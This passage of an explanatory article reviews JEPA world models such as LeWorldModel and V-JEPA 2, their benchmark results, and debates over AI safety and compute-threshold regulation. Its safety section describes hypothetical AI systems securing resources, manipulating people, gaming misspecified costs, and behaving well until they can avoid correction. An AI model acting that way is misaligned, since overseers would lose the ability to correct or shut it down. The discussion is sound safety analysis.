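| Reacher | move a two-jointed arm into a target pose | LeWorldModel ahead of both |
| OGBench-Cube | pick up a cube with a robot arm and place it | DINO-WM slightly ahead of LeWorldModel |
| Two-Room | steer a dot through a door into another room | both rivals ahead of LeWorldModel |

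The Push-T figures are averages over three trained copies of each model, tested on the same 50 cases. LeWorldModel's lead over DINO-WM is therefore only two successes in 50, and its own copies varied by nearly that much. Its lead over PLDM is more reliable, but depends on the training settings. Without dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, LeWorldModel scored 78%, the same as PLDM. Making the predictor larger lowered LeWorldModel's success rate from 96% to 87%.

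The tests were also short. Each one began at a random moment in a recorded episode, and the goal was a picture of the same scene 25 timesteps later. The system had 50 timesteps to reach that goal. Push-T recordings last 196 timesteps on average, so the goal was about an eighth of an episode away from the start.

LeWorldModel's clearest advantage is speed. It makes a plan in 0.98 seconds, 48 times faster than DINO-WM's 47 seconds, according to Agenda Digitale's *World model su GPU*. DINO-WM is slower because it uses about 200 times as many tokens to describe each image. A robot that acts ten times a second would finish a 25-timestep plan in 2.5 seconds, so LeWorldModel could have the next plan ready in time. With DINO-WM, the robot would stand still for most of a minute. When Maes and colleagues gave both planners the same amount of computation, LeWorldModel did much better on Push-T and also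 on the cube task, which it narrowly lost without that constraint.

The LeWorldModel paper acknowledges that, besides planning only a short way ahead, the model needs recordings that cover most of what can happen in its environment, labelled with the action taken at each step. The Push-T recordings contain 3.9 million timesteps, or about 109 hours at ten a second, all for pushing one block around a flat surface.

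### What the summaries contain

Maes and colleagues tested what information LeWorldModel's summaries contain by training small networks, called probes, to predict physical quantities from the 192 numbers in each summary. They measured the correlation between the predictions and the true values, where 1 is perfect.

On Push-T, even a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the numbers, reached a correlation of 0.99 for the block's position and 0.90 for its angle. On the cube task, the correlation was above 0.99 for the cube's position, but even a more powerful probe reached only 0.16 for the direction the cube faced and 0.21 for the gripper's rotation. The same kind of probe on DINO-WM's summaries reached 0.30 for the cube's direction and 0.92 for the gripper's rotation. The researchers suggest that DINO-WM does better on rotation because DINOv2 was pretrained on far more images.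 Rotation matters little for a cube, but a robot picking up a mug by its handle needs to know which way the handle points.

The model also detected impossible events. The researchers measured its prediction error in three of the environments. The error rose sharply when an object jumped to a random place. It rose less when an object suddenly changed colour, and that rise wasn't statistically significant. The weaker response to colour is useful for planning, since colour rarely affects where things will move.

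A model can encode positions accurately and still plan poorly. In Two-Room, a linear probe recovered the dot's position almost perfectly from LeWorldModel's summaries (0.996) and less accurately from DINO-WM's (0.82), but DINO-WM reached the goal more often. Maes and colleagues suspect that LeWorldModel's predictions or the planning method caused its weaker results.

### Real arms, after a million hours of video

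V-JEPA 2 (2025), from Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta, applied the same approach to physical robots with far more pretraining. Its encoder has about 1 billion parameters and learned by predicting summaries of hidden parts of videos. To make the robot version, V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"), the researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms, which included the arms' movements.

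They tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the recordings, and collected no new training data there. The planner worked towards a picture of the goal, as LeWorldModel's does. The table shows success rates averaged over the two laboratories, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. Octo is a robot policy that reacts without planning.

| Task | Octo (%) | V-JEPA 2-AC (%) |
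|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a point | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10 | 65 |

These are good results for a robot in an unfamiliar room, but the researchers gave it a lot of help. For pick-and-place tasks, they supplied pictures of intermediate goals, such as the object already in the gripper. They also tried several camera positions before choosing one that worked. Planning took about 16 seconds for each small movement, so a task with 15 movements would need four minutes of planning.

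V-JEPA 2 used little robot data, but it was pretrained on a million hours of video, about 16,000 times the length of the robot recordings. DINO-WM also depends on pretraining. Of the systems covered so far, only LeWorldModel and PLDM learn entirely from recordings of their own task, and neither has to operate in a real room. Small planners that work outside a simulation may therefore need a large pretrained encoder, although V-JEPA 2's encoder was much cheaper to train than a leading language model.

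### Longer plans

Planning towards a picture of the goal works badly when the agent must first move away from the goal. In Two-Room, a dot may be just across the wall from its goal but far from the door. If the plans the planner considers are too short to reach the door, the best-scoring plan is to press against the wall. A robot arm has the same problem when fetching a cup means first moving away from where the cup belongs.

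One solution is to change what the planner measures. A value function estimates the effort needed to reach a goal from a given state, so it can give a high estimate for a position behind a wall. Matthieu Destrade, LeCun and colleagues trained a JEPA model so that the distance between two summaries approximates this effort instead of visual similarity. Planning improved on simple control tasks. The learned distance supplies part of the critic, a component of LeCun's 2022 design that LeWorldModel leaves out.

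Ying Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model's summaries to follow straighter paths as a scene changes. On a straighter path, the direct distance to the goal is closer to the distance the system still has to travel. LeWorldModel's paths on Push-T also became straighter during training, although its loss has no term for straightness. They ended up straighter than the paths of PLDM, whose loss includes a term meant to make paths smooth.

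Another approach is to plan at two levels, as LeCun proposed. Wancong Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one world model to predict over long stretches and another to predict small movements. The planner uses the first model to find a rough route to the final goal, and the states along that route become goals for planning with the second. Given only a picture of the finished task, a real robot arm using this method picked up an object and placed it in 70% of attempts, while a single-level planner never succeeded. The two-level planner found the intermediate goals itself, whereas V-JEPA 2's researchers had to supply them. But this was one short task, and the result doesn't show how a machine would divide up an unfamiliar job such as cleaning a kitchen.

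### When does training recover the real variables?

A planner would be easier to trust if its summaries corresponded to real quantities such as position and speed. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that LeJEPA training produces such summaries under certain conditions. LeJEPA is the method from which LeWorldModel takes SIGReg. It trains a network to give similar summaries to two related views, such as nearby frames of a video, while SIGReg keeps the summaries spread out. LeJEPA uses no actions and no predictor.

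The theorem concerns a world with N hidden variables, z, which a camera turns into images in some complicated way. It assumes that:

- The variables are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
- The variables have the same distribution in both views.
- Each variable changes between views according to z' = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × η, where ρ is between 0 and 1 and η is random noise that also follows a bell curve.
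- The summary contains exactly N numbers, and SIGReg has succeeded fully in giving them a bell-curve distribution.

Under these conditions, the loss is lowest only when the summary is Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection. The network has then recovered the true variables, except for the directions of the axes.

The proof depends on how well different features of the world persist from one view to the next. Suppose a variable's correlation between two views, ρ, is 0.9. A summary proportional to the variable also has a correlation of 0.9, while one based on its square has a correlation of 0.81 and one based on its cube about 0.73. Training rewards agreement between views, so any nonlinear distortion of a variable raises the loss.

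Klindt and colleagues also prove the converse. Among worlds with independent variables, a stable distribution and noise that adds to each variable, the guarantee holds only for the bell curve. They checked their proofs with the program Lean, taking some standard results as given.

Real training never reaches the exact minimum, so they also bound the average squared error of the recovered variables:

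error ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

δ measures how far the loss is above its minimum, and ε measures how far the summaries are from the required spread. With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.05, D is 0.10 and the error is at most 0.12. With ρ = 0.99 and the same δ and ε, the bound on the error rises to 1.83, which makes it nearly useless for variables with a variance of 1. Very similar frames are easy to match whatever the network has learned, so training must be much more exact to give the same guarantee.

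If the theorem's conditions hold, the rotation doesn't change the distances between points, so a planner that compares each state with an encoded goal by distance chooses the same actions as it would with the true variables. But before applying a safety rule about a single variable, such as the maximum height of an arm, someone must find out which direction in the summary corresponds to height.

Ordinary scenes break the assumptions. For example, a gripper and the cup it holds move together, so their positions aren't independent. The way people collect data can break them too. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a test with a simulated two-jointed arm. LeJEPA recovered about 95% of the variation in the joint angles when the training data covered all poses evenly, but never more than half when the data came from an arm pursuing goals. Companies usually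 have goal-directed data, because their robots are busy working and rarely explore at random.

A planner can still succeed when recovery is poor. Maes and colleagues recorded their Reacher data from an arm pursuing goals, yet LeWorldModel beat both rivals there. It lost to both in Two-Room, even though it recovered the dot's position almost perfectly. Over such short distances, a planner's success seems to depend at least as much on its predictions and its measure of progress as on recovery. Tech Times also reports a second preprint from LeCun's group, which presents a benchmark on which current world models proved brittle.

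### Rivals that generate video or act directly

Most researchers who build world models don't use JEPA. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) classified 163 world models that respond to actions or other inputs. Only five were JEPA models, while 100 used the two main techniques for generating images and video. Another 29 were latent-dynamics models, which predict a compact state like JEPA models do, but often learn to reconstruct the image from it.

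The best-known latent-dynamics models belong to the Dreamer series. Dreamer trains a policy on experience simulated by its world model. The policy then chooses actions directly, without a planning search. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings.

Dreamer 4 (2025), by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, is a video-generating model with about 2 billion parameters, which is still small by today's standards. It learned Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the game during training. It was the first system to obtain diamonds this way, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It succeeded in only 0.7% of attempts, but the task is hundreds of times longer than LeWorldModel's tests of 50 timesteps.

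Assran and colleagues made a more direct comparison with Nvidia's Cosmos, which also predicts video. They adapted it to the same robot recordings as V-JEPA 2-AC and tested both in one of their laboratories. Cosmos took four minutes to plan each movement, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and compared ten times as many candidate plans. Cosmos moved the gripper to the right place in 80% of attempts, but never picked up and placed a cup or a box. V-JEPA 2-AC placed the cup in 80% of attempts and the box in 50%. V-JEPA 2's developers ran the comparison, and a team that specialised in Cosmos might have got better results from it. But the large difference in planning time follows from the design, because Cosmos has to generate images that the planner doesn't need.

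Cosmos also took much more compute to train. Nvidia used a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips over three months for the whole family of models. If the cluster ran throughout at Epoch AI's suggested utilisation rate of 0.4, training used about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in total, more than GPT-4's training run. Because that total is spread over several models, any single one may not have passed 10^25 FLOP.

Video models also make mistakes that matter for robotics. Wang and colleagues list objects that appear or vanish, collisions that look wrong, and identical actions that have different results at different times. Only six of the 163 systems let another program query an object's state or physical properties while the model runs. A guardrail would need that information, and JEPA's summaries lack it too.

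A third approach further trains a vision-language model, which can already recognise objects and follow instructions, to output robot movements. The company Physical Intelligence built its policy π0 (2024) from a 3-billion-parameter model of this kind and about 10,000 hours of robot data. It can fold laundry taken from a dryer, a much longer and messier job than moving a cup. For now, policies like π0 can do more than V-JEPA 2-AC, which shows how much a planner can do with little robot data. But π0 learned from over 160 times as many hours of robot data, and a fair comparison would require the same robot, tasks and training data.

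This rivalry only partly matches the dispute over very large training runs, because π0 and Dreamer 4 are both small models and neither plans by search when it acts. For many robot tasks, the scarce resource is recorded experience with robots, which a developer can't get simply by buying more chips.

### The language model that was 660 times larger

The study behind Cadot (2026), *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, measured something much narrower than the article claims. The article, published by the French site Numerama on 2 November 2026, reported that a small model trained on good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. Its headline suggests that LeCun may have proof that a language model's size doesn't determine its quality.

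*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) examines the idea that models trained separately on text and on images come to organise the world in the same way. It measures this with 1,024 images and their captions. A text model turns each caption into a list of numbers, and a caption's neighbours are the ten others with the most similar lists. DINOv2, an image model, finds each image's ten neighbours in the same way. The score is the share of neighbours the two models have in common. For example, a photo of a harbour and its caption might both have other harbours and ships as neighbours.

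| Text model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Text JEPA | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |
| Next-token model trained on the same text as the JEPA | 109 million | 0.111 |
| Chance | – | 0.01 |

The small model shared about 1.8 out of ten neighbours with DINOv2, and the large one shared about 1.5. The small model also scored higher when the researchers replaced DINOv2 with other vision models. But the test doesn't measure whether either model can answer a question, write a sentence, predict the result of an action or make a plan. A language model can be much more capable and still group captions differently from a vision model, because it also has to represent grammar, style and many subjects that no photograph shows.

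The small model had unusually suitable training data. It was trained to give similar summaries to different descriptions of the same picture, using text about 940 million web images. Each image had its original web text and two captions generated from the image by a program built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and an image encoder trained on matched pictures and text. The small model's training text therefore contained visual knowledge from larger models.

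The captions strongly affected the score. In a smaller experiment, it was 0.107 with the program's descriptions, but 0.060 when the second description was only a paraphrase of the web text. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that their comparison with large language models relies on these captions.

The small text JEPA was trained on 116 billion tokens, which took about 8 × 10^19 FLOP by the usual formula. That is about a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to train Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens. But the text JEPA also depends on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, whose pretraining took about 9,000 times as much compute as the JEPA's own training. Like a distilled model, it is therefore not evidence that the field could do without larger runs.

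The comparison with next-token training is more convincing. With the same text and a network of the same size, a model that predicted the next token scored 0.111 after 900 million training samples. The JEPA scored 0.109 after only 21.6 million, about 42 times fewer. The comparison still somewhat favours the JEPA, because the researchers tuned the settings only for the JEPA. One of its four training runs scored 0.121 instead of about 0.184 after they changed the weight of the SIGReg term. The average of all four was 0.168, still above Qwen's score.

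The study also proves that separately trained JEPA models learn the same summaries, up to a rotation, if each learns from pairs of observations that connect the same situations. The proof covers networks that compare two summaries directly, but not world models that predict the result of an action, so it offers no guarantee for a planner such as LeWorldModel's.

Scale still seems to matter. The JEPA's scores rose as it learned from more images, and Balestriero and LeCun fitted a scaling law to the improvement. Their evidence supports the claim that a better choice of training examples can save a lot of compute on one task, but it doesn't show whether a small model could replace a large one at writing or programming.

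### What AMI Labs has raised and shown

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Agenda Digitale, which calls this the largest seed round in European history. The investors, who include Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota Ventures and Jeff Bezos's investment company, valued AMI at $3.5 billion before the new money. The $1.03 billion would pay for two training runs the size of Grok 4's, so AMI isn't limited to models that train on one chip.

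AMI promises systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason, plan and stay under human control. It hopes to use them in fields including industry, robotics and health care. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said at the time of the funding that the company would start with fundamental research and would not release a product within a few months, as an ordinary software company might.

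Investors have therefore paid for a research programme whose main results mostly came from outside AMI. Meta developed V-JEPA 2, and the papers on LeWorldModel and on when LeJEPA recovers the world's variables list universities and other institutions, but not AMI, as affiliations. The October 2026 study does list AMI, and both authors work there as well as at universities, but it examines how captions and images relate and includes no robot or planner.

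## What does the dispute change for safety and for rules on training compute?

AMI promises machines that stay under human control, and LeCun bases that promise on the machines' explicit objectives. If he is right, planners would be safer and cheaper to train than language models. The dispute over scale also matters to regulators, because laws in Europe and California use the size of a training run to determine which developers need the closest supervision.

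### Would explicit objectives make a system safe?

Developers control a language model's behaviour mostly through further training. They show it good answers and reward it for refusing harmful requests, but they can't be sure it will behave the same way when a request is unlike anything in training.

If the penalty for breaking a guardrail is large enough, LeCun's planner would reject any plan that it predicts will break one, whatever the user asks for. The guardrails stay fixed during training and apply at every level of planning. LeCun concludes that guardrails can make such systems "safe by construction". An engineer could tighten a rule by editing one term of the cost function, without retraining the rest of the system.

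This assumes that somebody can specify the right costs. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that nobody yet knows how to do this. He begins with the drives LeCun suggests, such as hunger, pain and curiosity. A robot that incurs a cost when its battery is low has a reason to secure its own electricity supply, in case people refuse to recharge it. A capable enough robot might charm them into helping, or make sure it never needs their permission.

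Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence. Many different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, including staying switched on, gaining resources and preventing people from changing the goal. Deleting the battery cost wouldn't remove the problem, because a machine whose goal is to design a better solar cell would also fail if someone turned it off.

LeCun's list also includes friendlier drives, such as a reward for seeing joy in nearby people, but he doesn't explain how a program would measure joy. Byrnes considers one obvious method, in which people rate video frames for how happy the humans in them look, a network learns to predict the ratings, and the designers freeze that network and use it as a cost function. The machine could then score very well by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin. Byrnes guesses that some failure of this general kind is fairly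 likely, and he sees no strong reason in the design to expect otherwise.

The critic has a similar weakness. It learns from costs the machine has already experienced, so it may badly misjudge a plan unlike anything the machine has tried.

A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that LeCun's cost module would read the world model's summaries instead of raw video. Byrnes answered that people would find summaries harder to label, and that the summaries would change as the world model learned while the cost stayed fixed. The theorem by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero shows that even ideal training recovers the world's variables only up to a rotation. After retraining from scratch, the direction that used to represent an arm's height might therefore represent something else, and a fixed cost would then penalise the wrong thing.

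### How a planner finds the mistakes in its own model

Suppose a robot has to carry a wet cup of water to a sink. Its objective assigns a penalty of 2 to carrying the cup slowly, for time and energy, and 1 to swinging it across quickly. A guardrail adds 100 if the cup falls. The world model was trained on very few wet cups, so it wrongly predicts that the cup will stay in the gripper during one particular swing. The planner chooses that swing because its predicted penalty is only 1. The designers wrote the guardrail correctly, but the planner applied it to a prediction in which the cup doesn't fall.

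More search can make this worse, even if the world model's accuracy stays the same. Suppose one plan in 10,000 contains such an error, and that the error makes it look better than every sound plan. A planner that samples ten plans at random has a 0.1% chance of choosing a flawed one. If it samples 9,000, the number LeWorldModel's planner evaluates for one decision, the chance is 59%, and with 50,000 it is over 99%.

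The same thing happened when Snell and colleagues used beam search with a learned verifier. On easy problems, more search found wrong answers that scored well. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), Byrnes describes a student who used simulated evolution to produce a program that played a form of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. The program learned to win by requesting squares so far away that its opponent crashed.

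Designers can reduce the danger by penalising uncertainty. They could train five world models and judge each plan by the worst of the five predictions. If even one model predicts that the swing will drop the cup, the swing gets a penalty of 101 and the robot carries the cup slowly. This method fails when all five models make the same mistake, which is likely if they learned from the same recordings.

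LeCun's slides mention planning for the worst case and list planning with inaccurate world models as an unsolved problem, so he accepts part of the criticism. Byrnes adds that the obvious ways to penalize unfamiliar plans would also stop a machine from learning or inventing anything new. That would matter little for a warehouse robot, but it would defeat the purpose of a machine meant to do research.

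### LeCun's answers

LeCun's 2024 slides address the general worry, though they don't reply to Byrnes directly. LeCun expects developers to get objectives right through trial and error in closed test environments. He compares this to lawmaking, which societies already use to set objectives for people and "superhuman entities". He thinks that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that people who fear a robot takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. If criminals build a harmful system, he expects better systems to stop it.

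The point about domination doesn't address Byrnes's argument, which doesn't require the robot with the low battery to want to rule anyone. The comparison to lawmaking isn't very reassuring either, because people and companies often find loopholes. LeCun's best answer is trial and error, which engineers already use to fix planners. It works as long as people can see a failure and switch the machine off. Byrnes worries that a much more capable planner would predict the correction and behave well until it could avoid being corrected.

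Another reply to Byrnes, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), suggests changing LeCun's architecture. Its writer, commenting under Byrnes's post, proposed adding networks that translate the world model's summaries into text, and updating the model's higher levels very slowly so that people can keep up. Those levels might have to stay almost the same for five years at a time, which few companies would accept.

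LeCun's claim is mostly reasonable for small planners. A network that pushes a block has neither the knowledge nor the options to resist its designers, and they can fix each fault as they find it. His guardrails for a machine with general ability still need to be researched. Byrnes himself thinks a solution probably exists, since people are sometimes kind.

Byrnes also reverses LeCun's ranking. He mostly exempts today's language models from his criticism because they learn mainly by imitating people. That reason is weaker for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which are also trained to maximize a score.

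### Bounded services and a predictor without goals

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a different route to safety in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He imagined many AI services, each with a limited task, budget and deadline. One service might design a bridge and another might check the design for flaws, while people would decide whether to build it. Together, the services could exceed human ability in every field, although none would pursue a long-term goal. Safety would come from the limits on each task and from separating the work of proposing a plan from the decision to approve it.

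Specialists such as AlphaGeometry fit this picture well. But customers often want a system that finishes the job without asking, and developers already connect models and tools into agents that do this. A combination of bounded services can pursue a long-term goal even if none of the services does so alone.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, would remove the goals instead. In 2025, he and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that forms theories to explain its observations and answers questions with probabilities. Compared with LeCun's design, it keeps the world model but drops the actor and cost modules. It could also serve as a guardrail for other systems, blocking a proposed action if it estimates that the probability of serious harm is too high.

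However, a user could turn such a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal. An agent that searches for actions the predictor will approve can also find actions it approves by mistake. Bengio would address this by having the system weigh many theories at once, so that it gives cautious probabilities in unfamiliar situations. His proposal does not support the case for small training runs, because he expects more computation to make the predictor more accurate.

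### Why laws count operations

Regulators would like to supervise AI models according to what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training. Developers can estimate training compute beforehand from the planned size of the model and its training data. More capable models also tend to use more compute, and very large runs cost so much that a high compute threshold exempts nearly all universities and small companies.

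Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to carry "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission fine developers from August 2026. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, based on evidence such as its abilities or number of users.

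The Commission's 2025 guidelines use a lower figure to help decide which models count as general-purpose at all. They suggest 10^23 FLOP, combined with the ability to generate language, images or video. Developers of these models have lighter duties, such as documenting them and respecting copyright.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report with each new model and normally tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training run falls between the European and Californian thresholds and that Grok 4's exceeds both.

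### What the thresholds miss

Falling compute requirements weaken any fixed threshold. DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks with about a sixth of the training compute, so the European threshold would cover GPT-4 but not the stronger DeepSeek-V3. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 10^25 in two years if requirements fall 3x a year, or in one year if they fall 10x. Meanwhile, leading developers keep buying more compute, so the same threshold covers more models every year.

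The compute behind a distilled model is harder to count. The AI Act's introductory text includes compute used to generate synthetic data, but doesn't mention compute used to train the model that generates it. Generating R1's 800,000 training samples took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, one twenty-thousandth of the European threshold.

The student's extra training also takes little compute. One pass through those samples takes a 32-billion-parameter student about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.04% of its pretraining compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could therefore turn an ordinary model into a strong reasoning model without taking on a provider's duties.

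Neither law counts run-time search in a model's training total. In Jones's Hex experiments, a player with a tenth of the training compute could catch up by searching 15 times as much. Language models need a reliable way to check answers to benefit as much from search, so this loophole is narrower for them. Heavy search also requires a lot of chips for as long as people use the system, so a developer can't offer it cheaply to millions of users.

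Compute thresholds are least useful for regulating narrow systems. Training all of AlphaFold 2's networks took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the European threshold, and a model for designing dangerous proteins might need no more. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Act instead regulates many narrow systems by their use. Its rules for high-risk uses, which have not yet taken effect, will cover programs that screen job applicants, whatever their size.

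### A first filter or a poor proxy?

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, also argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict particular abilities. She expected that the compute thresholds governments had chosen would fail to reduce risk. She recommended adjusting the thresholds as the field changes and using an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

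Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that regulators should use compute to choose which models to examine, then use the results to decide what the developer has to do. A first filter has to be easy to check, available before training and hard to evade, but it doesn't need to measure danger accurately. A compute threshold is fairly hard to evade because a developer who uses less compute usually gets a weaker model. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk and that regulators will have to update the thresholds.

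These positions overlap, since Hooker also wants to keep compute as one measure among several. The rules differ in how they can respond to a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold. The Commission can designate such a model itself and can also change the threshold. California's officials can only recommend a new definition to the legislature, in yearly reviews that start in 2027. Hooker's criticism therefore applies more strongly to California's law, although a threshold of 10^26 suits a law aimed only at the few largest developers.

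### Limiting research as well as compute

If small runs could produce very dangerous systems, governments would have to watch more than large data centers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) accept this and draft a treaty to address it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They aim to stop anyone from building AI that greatly exceeds people at all cognitive tasks until researchers know how to make it safe.

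The agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. The table applies the three sets of rules to runs described earlier, as if each were starting now.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Above the EU threshold? | Above California's? | Under the draft treaty |
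|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | about 10^18 | no | no | free |
| AlphaFold 2, one network | 3 × 10^21 | no | no | free |
| Seed-Coder 8B | 3 × 10^23 | no | no | needs approval |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.7 × 10^24 | no | no | banned |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | no | no | banned |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | yes | no | banned |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | yes | yes | banned |

The treaty would also require owners to place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10^24.

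Better methods would soon undermine that limit. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 3x a year, the draft's figure, then after one year those 16 chips could do in eight months what now takes them two years. At 20x a year, Scher's estimate elsewhere for catch-up progress, they could do it in about five weeks. Eventually home computers would be powerful enough, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor those even if it were possible. They also worry about sudden advances like the transformer and new approaches that need far less compute than deep learning.

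The draft therefore restricts research into methods that would greatly improve general-purpose models or make them much cheaper to train. The restrictions also cover training spread across many sites and the design of better AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or robots for particular tasks, would remain legal, and the treaty's technical body could permit larger runs for some of this work.

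These rules would directly affect developers who favor small models. Training LeWorldModel to push blocks would probably be legal, but AMI's pursuit of a general system probably wouldn't be. Semantic Tube Prediction, which its developers say needs only a sixteenth of the usual data, is the kind of advance the draft is meant to stop. Distillation would remain easier, because training a student model on R1's existing samples takes less than 10^22 FLOP, but it would spread existing abilities and probably wouldn't advance the frontier.

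Rules would be hardest to enforce on small training runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and they suggest interviews, checks on where people work and auditors inside some organisations. But they acknowledge that a new approach might need only a few people and ordinary hardware. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the ARC version of TRM on four H100s in about three days, a run that inspectors would have little chance of noticing.

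A government that can track researchers and forbid them to publish could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues respond that the present course is more dangerous, because ten or fewer people could end up controlling superintelligence. They propose narrow powers and international oversight as safeguards. Their response will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence may arrive soon. LeCun, who thinks human-level AI needs ideas nobody has had yet, warns in his slides against regulating open-source AI out of existence.

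The treaty would also let members attack, as a last resort, facilities where someone was trying to build superintelligence, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Satellites and power records can help confirm suspicions about a huge data center, but a government accused of hiding a dozen researchers with a new method that needs little compute would find it much harder to prove its innocence. The risk of a mistaken attack therefore grows as the necessary training run shrinks.

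MIRI concedes that governments lack the political will for such a treaty, though it thinks a crisis or public pressure could change that. It suggests starting with smaller steps, such as tracking chips, opening secure channels between American and Chinese officials, and giving advance notice of major training runs. Governments could take these steps without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, but advance notice wouldn't cover a small group whose method doesn't need a major training run.
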